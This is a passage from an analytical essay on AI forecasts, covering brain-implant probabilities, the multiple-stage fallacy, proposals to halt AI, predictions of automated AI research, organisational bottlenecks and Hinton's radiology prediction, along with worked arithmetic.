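The result is about 0.36%, or 1 in 280. Treating each step in turn as certain shows which matters most. If surgeons were certain to operate on healthy people, the total would rise only to 0.6%. If implants were certain to improve reasoning, it would rise to 1.8%, and if it were certain that the researchers could still improve on AI, it would rise to 3.6%. This last step matters most, and it depends more on AI than on implants. News about brain implants is mostly about operations and approvals, which affect the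 estimate least.

Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a forecaster instead got the 10% by averaging over two possible futures. In the first, which has an 80% chance, AI keeps improving quickly. It helps neuroscientists, so the first three steps have a 4% chance of all happening, but people with implants then have only a 1% chance of improving on what the best AI does alone. In the second, AI stalls or governments halt it. The first three steps then have a 2% chance of all happening, but people with implants have a 46% chance of improving on what the best AI does alone.

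The averages are the same as before, 3.6% for the first three steps and 10% for the last. But the true chance of all four is

0.8 × 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.46 ≈ 0.22%

and not 0.36%. The forecast is less likely than the simple product suggests because whatever makes good implants likely also makes them less useful. Dependence can work the other way too. If engineers could improve reasoning at all, they would probably have learned enough to improve it a lot, so the 30% in the table might be too low. Raising it to 60% would double the total.

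This method can give probabilities that are too low. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky later named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, especially by forgetting that a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is more likely to clear the next. One way to check for this is to ask how surprising each step would be if all the earlier ones had happened. For the implants, doubling each of the last three probabilities would still give only 2.9%.

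### Halting AI to enhance people first

If AI progress stalls or is halted, the forecast about implants has a 0.92% chance of coming true, 23 times its chance if AI keeps improving. Yudkowsky, Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (who posts as tsvibt) support a plan to halt AI and enhance people first, which follows roughly this logic. The plan depends on a halt, so it would not be refuted if AI overtook human enhancement without one.

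The plan therefore needs different tests, namely whether governments would agree to a halt, whether it would last long enough, and whether enhanced people could then make AI safe. If scientists take ten years to develop a strong genetic method, and the first children who benefit need 25 years to become researchers, the halt must last 35 years. If the halt has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it has about an even chance of lasting that long (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49), and if the yearly risk is 5%, it has about one chance in six. A method that worked on adults could shorten the wait by two decades, but nobody has one.

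Its supporters do well on the question about unwelcome conclusions, at least about the order, because they want enhanced people to come before autonomous AI but believe that by default they won't. They may be more hopeful about what enhanced people could do with the time, since no one has yet observed a person of the kind they describe.

### AI that replaces AI researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that AI research will soon no longer need human researchers. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI development. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

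The first milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world "with no AIs". It compares AI alone with people alone, so it could arrive while people still improve the results. Suppose a company's researchers make one unit of progress a month without AI, its AI makes 1.2 without people, and together they make two. The company would keep its AI if it had to choose, but it would do best to keep both. In chess, people could still help machines for 10 to 17 years after a machine beat the world champion. The milestone forecast for 2027 is comparable to that match, though the group expects people to stop helping much sooner afterward. AI that is better than top experts "at virtually all tasks" would meet a far higher standard and leave people little to add.

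The forecasters' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by any overall multiplier from 1.3 to 3. If AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80%, measured on a logarithmic scale, AI's own multiplier could be from 1.2 to 2.4.

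They then forecast the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about research gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. A fuller model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it seems, because much of the evidence comes from one company and one assessment of it. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

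The group deserves credit for publishing its record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, the year they considered most likely, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

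In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. Something that improbable now seems to have happened, so either the model or the new evidence is wrong. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report such a speed-up if it was real as if it wasn't. Someone who fully trusted the August model should then raise the chance that it was real from 4% to only about 29%. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model had been wrong. They may well be right, but after being so surprised within three months, they could be surprised again, in either direction.

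They find their conclusion unwelcome and ask companies to pause. This makes simple wishful thinking unlikely, although early dates also help people argue for a pause. Their forecast has a clear deadline, the end of 2027, but its central test is whether a company would rather give up all its people or all its AI. No company will have to make that choice, so someone will have to judge what a company would have chosen.

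### People and organisations as the slow step

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day as that forecast, and their view seems to contradict it. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of societal change will be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change" more than by what AI can do.

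Their example is medicine, where AI might find new drugs very quickly but clinical trials would still take years. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues also ask, as many people don't, whether trials could be faster too, for instance by doing part of the testing on computers. If that halved the testing time as well, the process would be three times as fast. People can therefore work on speeding up the slowest step, and AI may help them.

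This is a forecast about effects, and the AI Futures Project's is mostly about abilities, so both could be right. A laboratory might automate its research in 2027 while hospitals and courts change slowly for another decade. But the two groups disagree about research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. If reviewers start accepting the papers, Kapoor and colleagues will lose one of their best arguments.

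The slow pace of organisations also doesn't show that people improve what AI produces. A committee that takes six months to approve a new diagnostic program slows its adoption but may not improve it. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

The main weakness of their view is that it has no date or number attached, so almost any delay could count in its favour. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues instead that an earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), is popular because it is comforting, and the critic admits to wishing the essay were true. Why readers like an argument has no bearing on whether it is correct. The newer version is also less comforting, since it calls for serious reform of the institutions that people might hope would protect them.

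The table suggests what would count against each view. The dates are the forecasters' own.

| View | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: people link their brains to the cloud | 2030s | By the end of 2039, no healthy person has a link that improves their thinking |
| Musk: implants help people keep pace with AI | None | People with implants do no better with an AI than people using the same AI on a screen |
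| Merge Labs: one technology restores and augments | "Many years" | Patients regain lost functions, but healthy users gain nothing they couldn't get from other devices |
| Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen: halt AI, then enhance people | None | A long halt holds, and people still don't surpass the present human range |
| Lifland and colleagues: AI can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 | At the end of 2027, AI alone still does worse research than the best people without AI |
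| Kapoor and colleagues: people and organisations set the pace | None | AI transforms most industries within a year or two, before laws and organisations adapt |

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Because so many people overestimated how long machines would need human partners, forecasters today could easily overcorrect and underestimate it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

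Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Later that year, Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology and that radiologists' average income had risen to about $520,000. Hinton told the Times that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

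Part of his error was technical. Programs now match specialists on some kinds of scan, but AI alone still doesn't reliably beat radiologists. The rest of his error was treating one task as the whole job. In a 2013 study, Dhanoa and colleagues timed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals and found that interpreting images took only about 36% of their working time. Radiologists also advise other doctors, supervise scans and carry out procedures. If a machine did all the interpreting instantly, each radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or 1.56, times as many cases. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than 56%, and cheaper, faster scans encourage doctors to order more.

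If American programmes had acted on the forecast and stopped taking radiology trainees in 2017, hospitals would now be short of about 5,000 radiologists. Training takes about five years after medical school, so the first missing group would have been due to finish in 2022, and each group would have had roughly 1,000 people. Training too many would also have been a mistake, but a surplus of doctors is easier to correct than a shortage, because doctors can move to other work in less time than it takes to train new ones.

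### Why people stay after they stop helping

Radiologists may still improve the results, but even if they stopped doing so, the law is one of several things that would keep them at work. US federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, however well a program does it. Kapoor and colleagues also mention bans on legal advice from AI, which protect lawyers' work whether or not lawyers give better advice than AI.

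Liability can have the same effect even when no rule requires a person. Suppose a program working alone makes 10 errors in every 1,000 scans, and a physician's review raises that to 12. If no physician has signed the report, the hospital pays an average of $5,000 per error, or $50,000 in all. If a physician has signed it, the physician's insurer bears part of the cost and the hospital pays $2,000 per error, or $24,000. The reviews cost $20 a scan, which adds $20,000. The hospital spends $44,000 with the physician and $50,000 without, so it keeps the physician even though patients get slightly worse results.

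Customers may also want a person simply because it is a person. Altman thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI because "we are hard-wired to care about other people". Chess partly supports him. Engines have been far stronger than any grandmaster for years, but spectators still follow the human championship because they want to know which person will win. A patient may want to hear bad news from a doctor for similar reasons. This demand protects some jobs much better than others, since few people care whether a person checked their tax return.

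We therefore can't infer from employment figures whether people still improve the work, or from a trial in which AI does better alone that anyone will lose a job. Employment and people's contribution to the work can also diverge quickly. If a court ruling or a new insurance policy cut the cost of the program's unsigned errors from $5,000 to $4,000 each, the hospital would pay $40,000 without the physician and $44,000 with one. It would then have a reason to stop the reviews, although neither the program nor the physician had changed.
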